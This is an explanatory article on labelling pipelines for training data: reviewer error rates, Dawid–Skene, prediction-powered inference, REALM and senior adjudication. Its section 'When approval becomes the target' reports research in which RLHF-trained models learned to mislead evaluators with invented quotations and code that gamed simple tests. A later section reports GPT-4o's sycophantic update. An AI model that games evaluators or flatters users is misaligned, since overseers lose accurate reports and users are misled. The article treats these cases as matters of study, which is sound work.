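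### Applying the label step to 1,000 answers

The audit gives error rates for the two first-pass reviewers, so the third step can be done by hand. Each reviewer caught 71 of an estimated 192 errors (37%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 808 sound answers (2.4%).

The calculation is shorter with odds. Before anyone looks at the flags, the odds that an answer contains an error are 192 to 808, or 0.238. A reviewer is about 15.7 times as likely to flag an answer with an error as a sound one, so each flag multiplies the odds by 15.7. She is less likely to pass an answer with an error than a sound one, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.645.

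- With no flags, the odds are 0.238 × 0.645 × 0.645 = 0.099, which is a probability of 0.09.
- With one flag, they are 0.238 × 15.7 × 0.645 = 2.41, or 0.71.
- With two flags, they are 0.238 × 15.7 × 15.7 = 58.7, or 0.98.

The next table compares these results with the share of votes and with what the senior reviewers found.

| Flags | Answers | Share of votes | Dawid–Skene label step | Errors found by seniors |
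|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One | 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Two | 40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The first two rows match well. A single flag makes an error likely even though the other reviewer passed the answer, because these reviewers miss errors far more often than they invent them.

The calculation overstates the certainty in the last row because the reviewers share mistakes. If their false alarms were independent, the expected number of sound answers flagged by both would be about 0.4 out of 808, but they both flagged four. Chance alone would produce four or more about once in a thousand times, so something about those answers probably misled both reviewers. Perhaps each contained a true statement that sounds false. The reviewers also agreed on more real errors than independence predicts, 36 instead of 26, but the excess is proportionally much larger for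 false alarms.

The results depend heavily on where the error rates come from. The usual escalation rule labelled only 110 answers as errors, and by those labels each reviewer had caught 68% of the errors. With these rates, the same calculation gives an unflagged answer a 1% chance of containing an error, but the audit found errors in 10% of unflagged answers. Repeating the steps wouldn't reliably correct this, because many different error rates could produce the same flags from two reviewers.

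### Using the results as soft labels

The last column of the table can supply soft labels for later answers checked by the same reviewers: 0.10, 0.70 or 0.90, depending on the number of flags. In the original batch, the seniors have judged all 140 flagged answers and 100 of the unflagged ones, so those can keep their senior labels. The other 760 unflagged answers would each get 0.10.

A common training loss for a yes-or-no question is −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], where *q* is the target and *p* is the model's estimate. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a hard label of "sound" pushes the model towards complete confidence in each of the 760 answers, although about 76 of them contain errors. The soft label trains the model to be less confident, but it doesn't identify which answers contain the errors. To find those, the team needs evidence about individual answers, such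 as an LLM judge's objections.

A soft label can represent either a vote share or a probability of error. A target of 0.30 for "dismissive" might mean that 30% of readers found the reply dismissive. For a factual error, 0.30 would mean an estimated 30% chance that the answer is wrong. More checking should move that probability towards 0 or 1, but asking more readers only makes the vote share more precise. A vote share suits the tone question but is a poor substitute for a probability of error, as the single-flag row shows. The dataset should record which kind each soft label is.

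### Correcting a total with a small senior sample

Sometimes a team only wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain errors, so it doesn't need every label to be right. By 1970, statisticians had a design for this called double sampling. They classify a large sample with a cheap, fallible method, then reclassify a random part of it with an accurate but expensive one. The audit was a version of this, since it measured the error rate separately for answers with no flags, one flag and two.

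Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general framework in which a machine-learning model usually provides the cheap labels. For an average, their estimate is:

average cheap label over all items + average of (senior label − cheap label) over the senior sample

The second part, called the rectifier, estimates how far off the cheap labels are on average. The 95% confidence interval is the combined estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*V*(difference) ÷ *n* + *V*(cheap) ÷ *N*), where *V* is the variance, *n* is the number of senior labels and *N* is the number of cheap ones. Because the senior sample is small, the interval's width depends mainly on how much the difference between senior and cheap labels varies from item to item.

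Suppose a team has 20,000 new chatbot answers. Senior reviewers judge a random 500 and find errors in 100 of them. One first-pass reviewer has flagged 9% of the full set. Among the 500 answers the senior reviewers judged, he flagged 50, 40 of them correctly. An LLM judge has flagged 17% of the full set and 90 of the same 500 answers, 75 of them correctly.

| Labels used | Flagged in all 20,000 | Flagged in the 500 | Correction | Estimated share with errors |
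|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors only | – | – | – | 20% ± 3.5 |
| Seniors and first-pass reviewer | 9% | 10% | +10 points | 19% ± 3.2 |
| Seniors and LLM judge | 17% | 18% | +2 points | 19% ± 2.5 |

The first-pass reviewer adds little precision because he misses most errors. With the judge, 500 senior labels give about as narrow an interval as 960 would alone. Neither correction changes any of the 20,000 labels. If the team trained on the first-pass reviewer's labels, about 2,400 answers with missed errors would still be labeled "sound", even though the estimated total was about right.

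Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI estimates an average with the same formula that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues had acknowledged this connection. The older literature is useful to a labelling team because it covers how to divide senior judgments between groups and how to check where quick labels go wrong.

A newer version of the method multiplies the cheap labels by a weight, λ, which shrinks towards zero if they are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that a suitable λ can prevent the cheap labels from making it less precise. In practice, the team has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tuned version can then do worse than senior labels alone. It helps only if the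 cheap labels correlate strongly enough with the senior ones, given how many senior labels are available.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the first-pass labels must also be independent of the senior sample. If the team has tuned its LLM judge on those 500 answers, the judge will match the seniors better on them than on other answers, and the correction will be too small. A similar problem arises if seniors see the first-pass labels and tend to accept them.

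Applying the same correction to every group can bias comparisons between them. Suppose two chatbots both make errors in 20% of answers, but one writes so confidently that first-pass reviewers find errors in only 8% of its answers, compared with 16% for the other. Adding a shared correction of 8 points gives estimates of 16% and 24%, so the confident chatbot looks 8 points better. Mozer shows that a larger senior sample doesn't reduce this kind of bias. The team has to calculate a separate correction for each chatbot, with enough senior labels for both.

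Teams should allow for these differences when they plan the sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat cheap labels as correct will overestimate their ability to detect a difference and collect too few labels.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a related method for limiting the number of wrong labels in the dataset itself. The team chooses a maximum error rate, such as 5%. Experts label a small random sample, which shows how errors accumulate as the team accepts less certain AI labels. The method then sets an uncertainty cut-off, and experts label every item above it. With high probability, the finished dataset's error rate, measured against the experts' labels, stays within the limit.

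The savings were modest on difficult text. When GPT-4o labelled the political bias of news articles, it was wrong on 38% of them. Keeping the error rate within 5% required experts to label about 86% of the articles. Using both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and choosing between them for each article cut that to about 58%. On ImageNet photographs, experts needed to label only about 40%. This method sets the error rate and lets the cost vary, whereas Lin and colleagues' method spends a fixed budget. A simple rule was also tested on headlines about global warming. It sent experts every headline on which GPT-4o reported at least 10% uncertainty, and it left 10% of the labels wrong.

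### Learning reliability during training

Dawid–Skene settles the labels before training begins. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each reviewer's reliability while the language model learns. They assume that a reviewer either gives the label the model would predict or guesses:

probability of a reviewer's label = *b* × model's probability for that label + (1 − *b*) ÷ *K*

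*K* is the number of categories and *b*, between 0 and 1, is the reviewer's reliability. Training adjusts *b* and the model together. *b* rises if a reviewer's labels follow a pattern the model can learn from the text, and falls if they look like guesses, so that those labels have less effect on the model. The method requires a record of who gave each label but no correct answers, and it can work even when each item has only one label.

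Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four datasets with real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of a small language model trained on every available label. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels, which serves as the ceiling.

| Dataset | All labels, unaggregated | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
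| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity (film reviews) | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

On WikiToxicity, majority voting was worse than training on every label separately. When many labelers are unreliable, the vote can replace a mix of right and wrong labels with a single wrong one. REALM recovered most of the accuracy lost to bad labels on WikiAttack and WikiToxicity, and about two-fifths of it on SentPolarity. With only one label per comment on WikiAttack, it reached 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

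REALM made no real difference on GoEmotions. Trained raters of similar quality had labelled that dataset, so there was little to gain from trusting some more than others. The labels were still far from perfect, since clean ones would have added almost 9 points, but weighting raters can't fix mistakes that are spread evenly among them.

The other three results probably overstate the benefit in an ordinary project. Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed least and most with the reference labels, leaving out everyone in between. For WikiAttack, they used the bottom 150 and top 150 of 4,048 workers. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 780 million parameters, and they haven't shown that the gains persist in much larger models.

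Another simulation combined one good annotator, who was right 90% of the time, with two who were right only 10% of the time. On a set of four-option questions, Dawid–Skene led to 19.4% accuracy, worse than majority voting (43.0%) and REALM (56.6%), because it relied on the bad majority. This is an extreme test, since random guessing would be right 25% of the time and the two bad annotators did worse than that. But it shows how much both Dawid–Skene and REALM depend on the pool of annotators. REALM can also treat consistent answers as accurate, because reviewers who all share a misconception produce a pattern that the model can learn.

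REALM gives each reviewer one reliability score per task, although Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be good at some questions and poor at others within the same task. A pharmacist's score would average her knowledge of doses with her reading of the company's rules. The scores are also hard to estimate when there are only two categories. On one such dataset, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a score of 0.28, so a manager shouldn't use these scores to judge staff.

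### When to keep the disagreement

Reliability weights count disagreement as error, which Ghiasvand and colleagues say they intend. For questions about toxicity or tone, the discounted reviewers may be a minority who read the text carefully and object for good reason. If they are few, the model has less chance to learn the pattern in their labels and may weight those labels as guesses, in which case a company would lose the reactions it most needed to hear about.

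Two earlier methods that Ghiasvand and colleagues cite keep those reactions. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's label and found that this worked better than training on the majority vote. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" lets a model's users choose which mix of annotators it should reflect. A company could use this to predict how a jury of older patients would react to the blood-pressure reply, if enough older patients had labelled similar replies.

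However, a deployed system must sometimes follow one rule. The chatbot can't tell half of worried daughters to ring for help now and the other half to wait until morning because two reviewers disagreed about what "urgent" means. Once the senior reviewer has settled the meaning, her label should replace the others for that question, because a target of 50% unsafe would train the model to give uncertain answers to a question the company has settled. The readers' split over tone can stay in the data as a separate target.

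When a fact is uncertain, a team can train the model on the probability and make the decision afterwards. Suppose the team considers showing a wrong answer nine times as bad as withholding a sound one. It should then withhold any answer whose probability of error is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10. If it later decides that the two mistakes are equally bad, it can raise the cut-off to 0.50 without relabelling the data. These cut-offs depend on the model's probabilities being accurate, so the team has to check them against senior labels on new answers.

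## What the labels do to the trained model

The harm that wrong labels do to a model depends on their pattern as well as their number. More data helps when reviewers' mistakes are random, because correct labels on similar items outnumber the wrong ones. But if the mistakes are systematic, with reviewers mislabelling the same kind of item in the same way each time, the model learns the mistake as if it were part of the task.

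### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a team trains a model to spot factual errors in chatbot answers. The answers fall into ten equally common kinds, such as confident answers that give a wrong dose. For each kind, the model learns whichever label the reviewers gave most often. Reviewers get 20% of the labels wrong. Their mistakes could be random, so that every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, or systematic, so that they mislabel every answer of two kinds and get the other eight right.

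| Labelled examples of each kind | Kinds the model gets wrong, random mistakes | Kinds the model gets wrong, systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% |

Real labeling mistakes are usually a mix of random and systematic errors. Mistakes made in haste are mostly random, while those caused by missing knowledge or a gap in the guideline tend to be systematic. Reliability weights like those of Ghiasvand and colleagues don't remove mistakes that most reviewers share.

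Random mistakes also stop cancelling out when they mostly go in one direction. The first-pass reviewers in the 1,000-answer example caught only 37% of errors. Even if their misses were random, a type of answer that always contains an error would be labelled "sound" 63% of the time. A model that predicts the most likely label would then call these answers sound, and more data would reinforce this. If the model instead estimates the probability that an answer will be flagged, a low cut-off can still separate these answers, at 37%, from sound ones, at about 2%.

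Testing a model on labels from the same reviewers makes systematic mistakes hard to see. With 25 examples of each kind, the model trained on random mistakes is almost always right but matches only 80% of the reviewers' new labels, because 20% of those labels are wrong. The model trained on systematic mistakes gets a fifth of the answers wrong but still matches every label.

*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) found this reversal in models that predict where a person in an image is looking. When the researchers tested each model on the kind of labels it had learned from, one trained on machine labels had an average error of 0.172 and one trained on the dataset's own annotation had 0.210. When they tested against the annotation instead, a small model trained on machine labels had an error of 0.261, compared with 0.208 for its annotation-trained counterpart,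 even though they had replaced some of the machine labels with annotation. Some models trained on machine labels also got their best score on those labels very early in training, when they were giving almost the same answer for every image, so a team that used that score to choose a version would have picked a nearly useless one.

Optimization can make a systematic mistake much more common than it was in the data. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, and a chatbot writes that kind 5% of the time. If the company generates 16 drafts for each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep a bad answer of that kind 56% of the time. With 64 drafts, the figure rises to 96%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes the chatbot more likely to write whatever scores well.

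### Crowd labels and machine labels

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compared models trained on human labels with models trained on machine labels to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The researchers collected 277,902 comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to select 25,974 about immigration. Six crowd workers then labelled 5,000 of these. At least three workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the development and test sets, and one worker labelled each of the 3,800 training comments.

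GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an openly available model, labelled every comment in the pool by answering the same two questions as the crowd workers: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers trained each of four small language models ten times on each set of labels. The table gives the average F1 across the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the hostile and non-hostile classes weighted equally.

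| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost of labels | Average F1 | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.739 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 | 0.718–0.771 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | – | 0.710 | 0.692–0.724 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | – | 0.735 | 0.724–0.748 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the same number of crowd labels. Three of the four models did better when trained on GPT-5.2's larger set than on the crowd's labels, and the other did worse. Human labels for all 24,774 comments would have cost about $2,060 at the crowd's rate, and the study didn't test whether they would have been worth that cost.

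These results are impressive because the test favoured the crowd, whose members had also labelled the test set. They had confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile. The test labels seem fairly sound. The expert checked 120 comments and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

The study provides little evidence about adding expert adjudication to non-expert labels. Each human training label came from one crowd worker, with no second opinion or adjudication. The expert checked part of the test data and supplied no training labels. On average, the expert agreed with individual workers (a kappa of 0.65) more than the workers agreed with each other (0.47), so expert labels might have been less noisy, but it is unknown whether they would have trained a better model.

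The machine labels also contained a systematic mistake. On comments about border control, the share labelled hostile was 49 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for people, and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5. Two variants with different settings made the same mistake, and labelling more comments the same way would only repeat it. The topic was a small part of the data, so the effect on the overall scores was negligible. A team that checked only F1 would therefore miss the mistake, though people who argue about border policy on a site that used such a model would probably notice it.

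Models trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Models trained on crowd labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A pipeline that escalates only low-confidence items would therefore send people a smaller share of the errors when the model was trained on machine labels.

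The wording of the question also affected the trained models. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgment instead of two answers, models trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. The single question had led it to mark 62% of comments about welfare as hostile, compared with 34% when it answered the two questions separately. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026) reports a similar benefit with human labellers, whose labels were more consistent when they were asked about an object's visible properties instead of its name. All eight image models that the researchers trained did better with those labels.

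*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) compared models trained to sort camera images into four classes, using either 6,147 labels from one annotator or the same number from crowd workers, with the same mix of classes. The model trained on crowd labels was 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and increasing the number of crowd labels to 11,934 added another 4.1. The test labels also came from the crowd, so part of the gain may reflect where the crowd set the boundaries between classes. A gain of 3.0 points remained on a simpler good-or-poor decision, where the annotator and the crowd agreed about 90% of the time. This is consistent with Snow and colleagues' suggestion that a mix of labellers dilutes any one person's bias, which is also a risk with a single senior reviewer.

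### Correcting labels before training

In the studies so far, each set of labels came from a different source. Researchers can also keep one dataset, correct the labels that look wrong, and see whether the trained model improves.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this on four older datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source, such as an article and its summary. Four language models, including GPT-4, relabelled the data. Where their combined label differed from the original in the 640 test examples, two of the researchers judged the example themselves without seeing either label. They found that the original label was wrong in 6% to 21% of examples, depending on the dataset. Thomas and colleagues' example of discussion raising agreement came from this project.

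For comparison, Nahum and colleagues had untrained crowd workers label 400 of the examples, three to each example. The workers' raw agreement was 60.5%, but their kappa was only 0.07. The researchers had already rejected obviously invalid work, so ordinary crowd workers seem to have been a poor choice for this task. The researchers did not train a model on these crowd labels, so the low kappa doesn't show how such labels affect a model.

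In the training data, the researchers flagged labels that conflicted with the language models' high-confidence predictions, then either reversed or deleted them. This improved the trained models by up to 4%. Reversing or deleting the same number of labels at random gave no such benefit, so the gain came from choosing the right labels. Reversing worked better than deleting when the language models' confidence was very high. In the test examples, more than two-thirds of the labels that conflicted with predictions made at over 95% confidence were wrong. If the training data were similar, reversing such labels would correct more than twice as many as it spoiled.

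No expert checked the training labels, so this is evidence that correcting labels helps, but not that senior reviewers are the best people to do it. Senior reviewers might have avoided the spoiled labels, but at a much higher cost.

Nahum and colleagues also measured how correcting the test labels changed the scores of nine models. GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the datasets' own labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth, as would be expected if it had learned the datasets' mistakes. But, as in discrepant analysis, the check was one-sided. The experts saw only examples where the language models disagreed with the original label, and each label had just two possible values, so every correction matched the language models' label. GPT-4 had contributed to those labels. GPT-4o's score rose from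 0.81 to 0.91 even though it had not contributed, which is somewhat better evidence, but the two models may share mistakes.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people reviewed the machine labels that looked most suspicious, and the trained models generally improved as more labels were reviewed. When the review budget equaled the machine's error rate, the trained models still fell short of those trained on fully human labels, because the model that chose labels for review missed some mistakes. Increasing the budget by 10% nearly closed the gap on four of the six datasets. A team that expects 20% of its labels to be wrong should therefore plan to review more than 20% of them.

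Review can still fail if the reviewer has no way to fix the mistake. *Taurus* (2026) trained models to outline structures in CT scans, using machine-made outlines from either before or after a review step. On one dataset, review improved the overlap with human outlines by a median of 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 33 scans improving and 3 getting worse. On another, it made no difference. Some of that dataset's training outlines had the wrong orientation, and none of the available editing commands could repair them. Even on the first dataset, models trained on reviewed outlines reached only 0.699, compared with 0.975 for models trained on human ones. Comparing models trained with and without review comes close to testing an adjudication layer, but the *Taurus* pipeline includes a language model, so the result is not evidence about senior human reviewers.

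### A small adjudicated set for eye disease

Senior labels can also influence a model without being used to train it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues used a small set of senior labels to choose between versions of a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They trained the model on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades, some from a screening service's graders and some from ophthalmologists. The model learned to predict the two kinds of grade as separate targets.

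Three retinal specialists adjudicated another 3,737 photographs, equal to about 0.22% of the training set. Each graded them alone, then all three discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Krause and colleagues used these grades only for tuning, which means choosing settings such as image resolution and network design. They used the same procedure to grade the test photographs.

The adjudication corrected some systematic mistakes. On the test photographs, the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' consensus in 193 cases. Of these, 69 (36%) resulted from a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39, the graders had disagreed about whether a mark was a real feature or an artefact. Dust on a camera lens can leave the same spot on many photographs, so a model trained on labels that mistake the spot for disease could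 learn to make the same mistake.

Even a vote among the three specialists was less thorough than their discussion. Their vote before the discussion caught 88.1% of the cases that they later agreed were at least moderate. The same specialists set the standard, so this doesn't prove that the other 11.9% were real cases, but they set it after looking at the images again and agreeing on more precise definitions.

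The next table shows how well three versions of the model detected moderate or worse disease. The score is the probability that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthier one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Against the specialists' majority vote | Against their adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
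| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues conclude that adjudicating a small set allowed substantial improvements. Their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from adjudication, because the final model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network, and it combined the predictions of ten models. To isolate the effect, they would have had to tune a second model in the same way but with unadjudicated grades.

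The adjudicated grades did make one improvement easier to see. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges that matter most in mild disease, could be smaller than a pixel in the original low-resolution images. For mild disease, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. A team relying on the vote might have concluded that sharper images were not worth using. For moderate disease, the table shows a clear gain from sharper images by either standard.

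So the study supports putting scarce senior time into the labels used to choose between model versions. It doesn't show how training on adjudicated labels would affect a model, which Krause and colleagues leave to future work.

### Human checks in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave human labels a larger role in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of chatbot answers, each with a recorded preference, and selected 26 million to train a set of reward models. People verified a small set of the preferences, and language models labelled the rest.

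In the first stage, they repeated these steps eight times and accumulated about a million pairs:

1. People verify some pairs, following a detailed protocol.
2. The researchers train a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
3. For every verified pair, they retrieve similar unlabelled pairs, taking more of them where the reward model did badly. A pair that it gets wrong brings in eight others, and a pair for which it gives the right answer a 75% probability brings in two.
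4. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar pairs that people have verified.

The second stage involved no further human labelling. The researchers kept pairs whose recorded preference matched the reward model's ranking and used language models to relabel the others.

Which pairs were used for training mattered more than how many. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the starting model, but adding selected pairs kept improving it. Some of the discarded pairs were also useful because their labels were reliably wrong. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs and added them to the training data, the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

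In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues compared ways of selecting pairs in the first round. Selection by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human selection raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples improved their selection by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest their LLM judges may not have been good enough to work alone. Such judges may also repeat the crowd's preferences, since the ones Jha tested agreed more with crowd workers than with experts.

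The most useful result for designing a first pass comes from a comparison in which the same annotators labelled three similar subsets of the data, with more help each time.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools for checking | 74.2 |

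Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgments may not be real. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much larger than that difference. The same people did the work each time, so a difference in expertise can't explain that gain. Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up facts and have code run instead of judging by impression. These results are a good reason for a team to improve the first pass's instructions and tools before hiring more qualified people.

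The experiment is limited evidence for layering. It covered only the first of the eight rounds. The full protocol presumably took longer, and the study didn't give the three conditions equal budgets. No senior reviewer settled disagreements between first-pass reviewers. In this pipeline, the language models do most of the labelling and the human annotators provide the standard, so its success is stronger evidence for the value of a verified set than for that of a senior human layer.

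### When approval becomes the target

Reward models are usually built less carefully than this, and many are trained on quick judgments of approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained on such a reward. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. Another wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

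The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online had the passage and three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows the change in how often people approved an output, and how often they approved one that was wrong.

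| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but accuracy barely improved. The reading model presented invented quotations and statistics more convincingly and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tend to write. In one case, a trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator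 tried. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

Only the final evaluation had a time limit, so the results are hard to blame on hurried labels. One of the reading rewards came from people with no time limit, and false approvals still rose by 24 percentage points. The programming reward came from an automatic rule designed to imitate human testing. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. More time per label may therefore not be enough if people still judge by whether an argument sounds right.

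Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less. For the reading task, three to five people had established those answers without a time limit, so the reward came from slow, combined human judgment. This result is encouraging for senior labels on questions with a checkable answer, but every training item had a known correct answer, whereas a normal pipeline has senior labels for only some items. The reward also did not depend on the quality of the arguments, and people often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure".

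The experiment didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so it can't show whether experts would have been harder to mislead. It also used small language models from 2023. But it does show that reviewers' error rates can change when the model does. If first-pass reviewers catch 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, as in the first row, an audit of the old answers will greatly overstate the share they catch now.

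### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

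A thumbs-up is a good record of whether a user liked an answer, but weak evidence that the answer was good for them. Users who enjoy flattery will repeatedly mistake flattering answers for good ones, so collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had spent significant time with the model, but they didn't have the authority to stop the release. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good.

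The episode illustrates what can go wrong when a company treats popularity as proof of quality, but it is weaker evidence that expert reviewers would have prevented the problem. The testers were judging a finished model, not adjudicating the ratings that had trained it. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy and changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves.

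### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares models trained with and without senior adjudication on the same items and at equal cost, so a team can't tell whether the money spent on senior reviewers would have produced a better model if spent on more first-pass labels. Donhauser and colleagues compared models trained on expert and crowd labels for the same restaurant reviews, but their expert revised existing labels instead of adjudicating the crowd's, and the budgets were not equal.

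Suppose a first-pass judgment costs $1, a senior judgment costs $5, and a team has $3,000 to label chatbot answers for factual errors. A fair experiment could compare three ways to spend it:

- **More votes.** Three first-pass reviewers judge each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decides.
- **Adjudication.** Two first-pass reviewers judge each of the same 1,000 answers. Senior reviewers then judge the 100 or so disputed answers and another 100 that look suspicious or come from a random draw.
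- **More answers.** One first-pass reviewer judges each of 3,000 answers.

With the error rates from the earlier example, adjudication should give better labels than adding more votes. A majority of three would catch about 31% of the errors, while two reviewers with their disputes adjudicated would catch about 55%, before counting any found among the other 100 answers. It is uncertain whether that would make a noticeable difference to the trained model. Both reviewers missed most of the remaining errors, and if many of these are confident mistakes of the same kind, the model may learn to pass them in every condition.

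The team should train the same model several times on each set of labels and test each trained model on a random sample of new answers, including ones that first-pass reviewers would agree on. Senior reviewers who did not help label the training data should label the test answers. If the same people labeled both, the model trained on adjudicated labels would have an advantage just from matching their habits.

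The test would cost more than the training labels. If two models give different verdicts on 10% of answers, a test with 1,200 answers measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 1.8 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 4,800 answers. Getting one senior label for each answer, at $5 per label, would cost $24,000, which is eight times the budget for training labels in one condition.

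## Checking and documenting a pipeline

People who use a finished dataset often receive only one label per item and a paragraph about how the labels were made, which isn't enough to judge whether the senior review worked. The blood-pressure reply would be labeled "unsafe" whether the senior reviewer had read it carefully or clicked a button without reading it.

A full record of the reply would take only a few more lines. Suppose two nurses labelled it under version 3 of the guideline, one choosing "safe" after 50 seconds and the other "unsafe" after 70. The system escalated it because they disagreed. The senior reviewer spent four minutes on it, chose "unsafe" and noted that version 3 didn't define "urgent", so the team added a definition in version 4. From this record, a user of the dataset can tell that other replies labelled under version 3 may need rechecking if they tell people to wait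 for a pharmacist.

### Records to ask for

| Record | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a code for the reviewer and the date | Careless reviewers, copied labels, disagreement hidden by a majority vote |
| Reviewer pool, and how the project checked qualifications | People who lacked the necessary knowledge, or who weren't the group whose reactions the project wanted |
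| Time spent on each item | Rushed judgments, and senior decisions too quick to have included reading |
| Reason for escalation | Kinds of error that had no route to a senior reviewer |
| Labels before and after adjudication | Seniors who nearly always side with the same reviewer or never choose a third answer |
| Guideline version behind each label | Items labelled under a rule that later changed |
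| Audit results, and how the project drew the sample | Errors in labels that nobody disputed, and errors by the seniors themselves |

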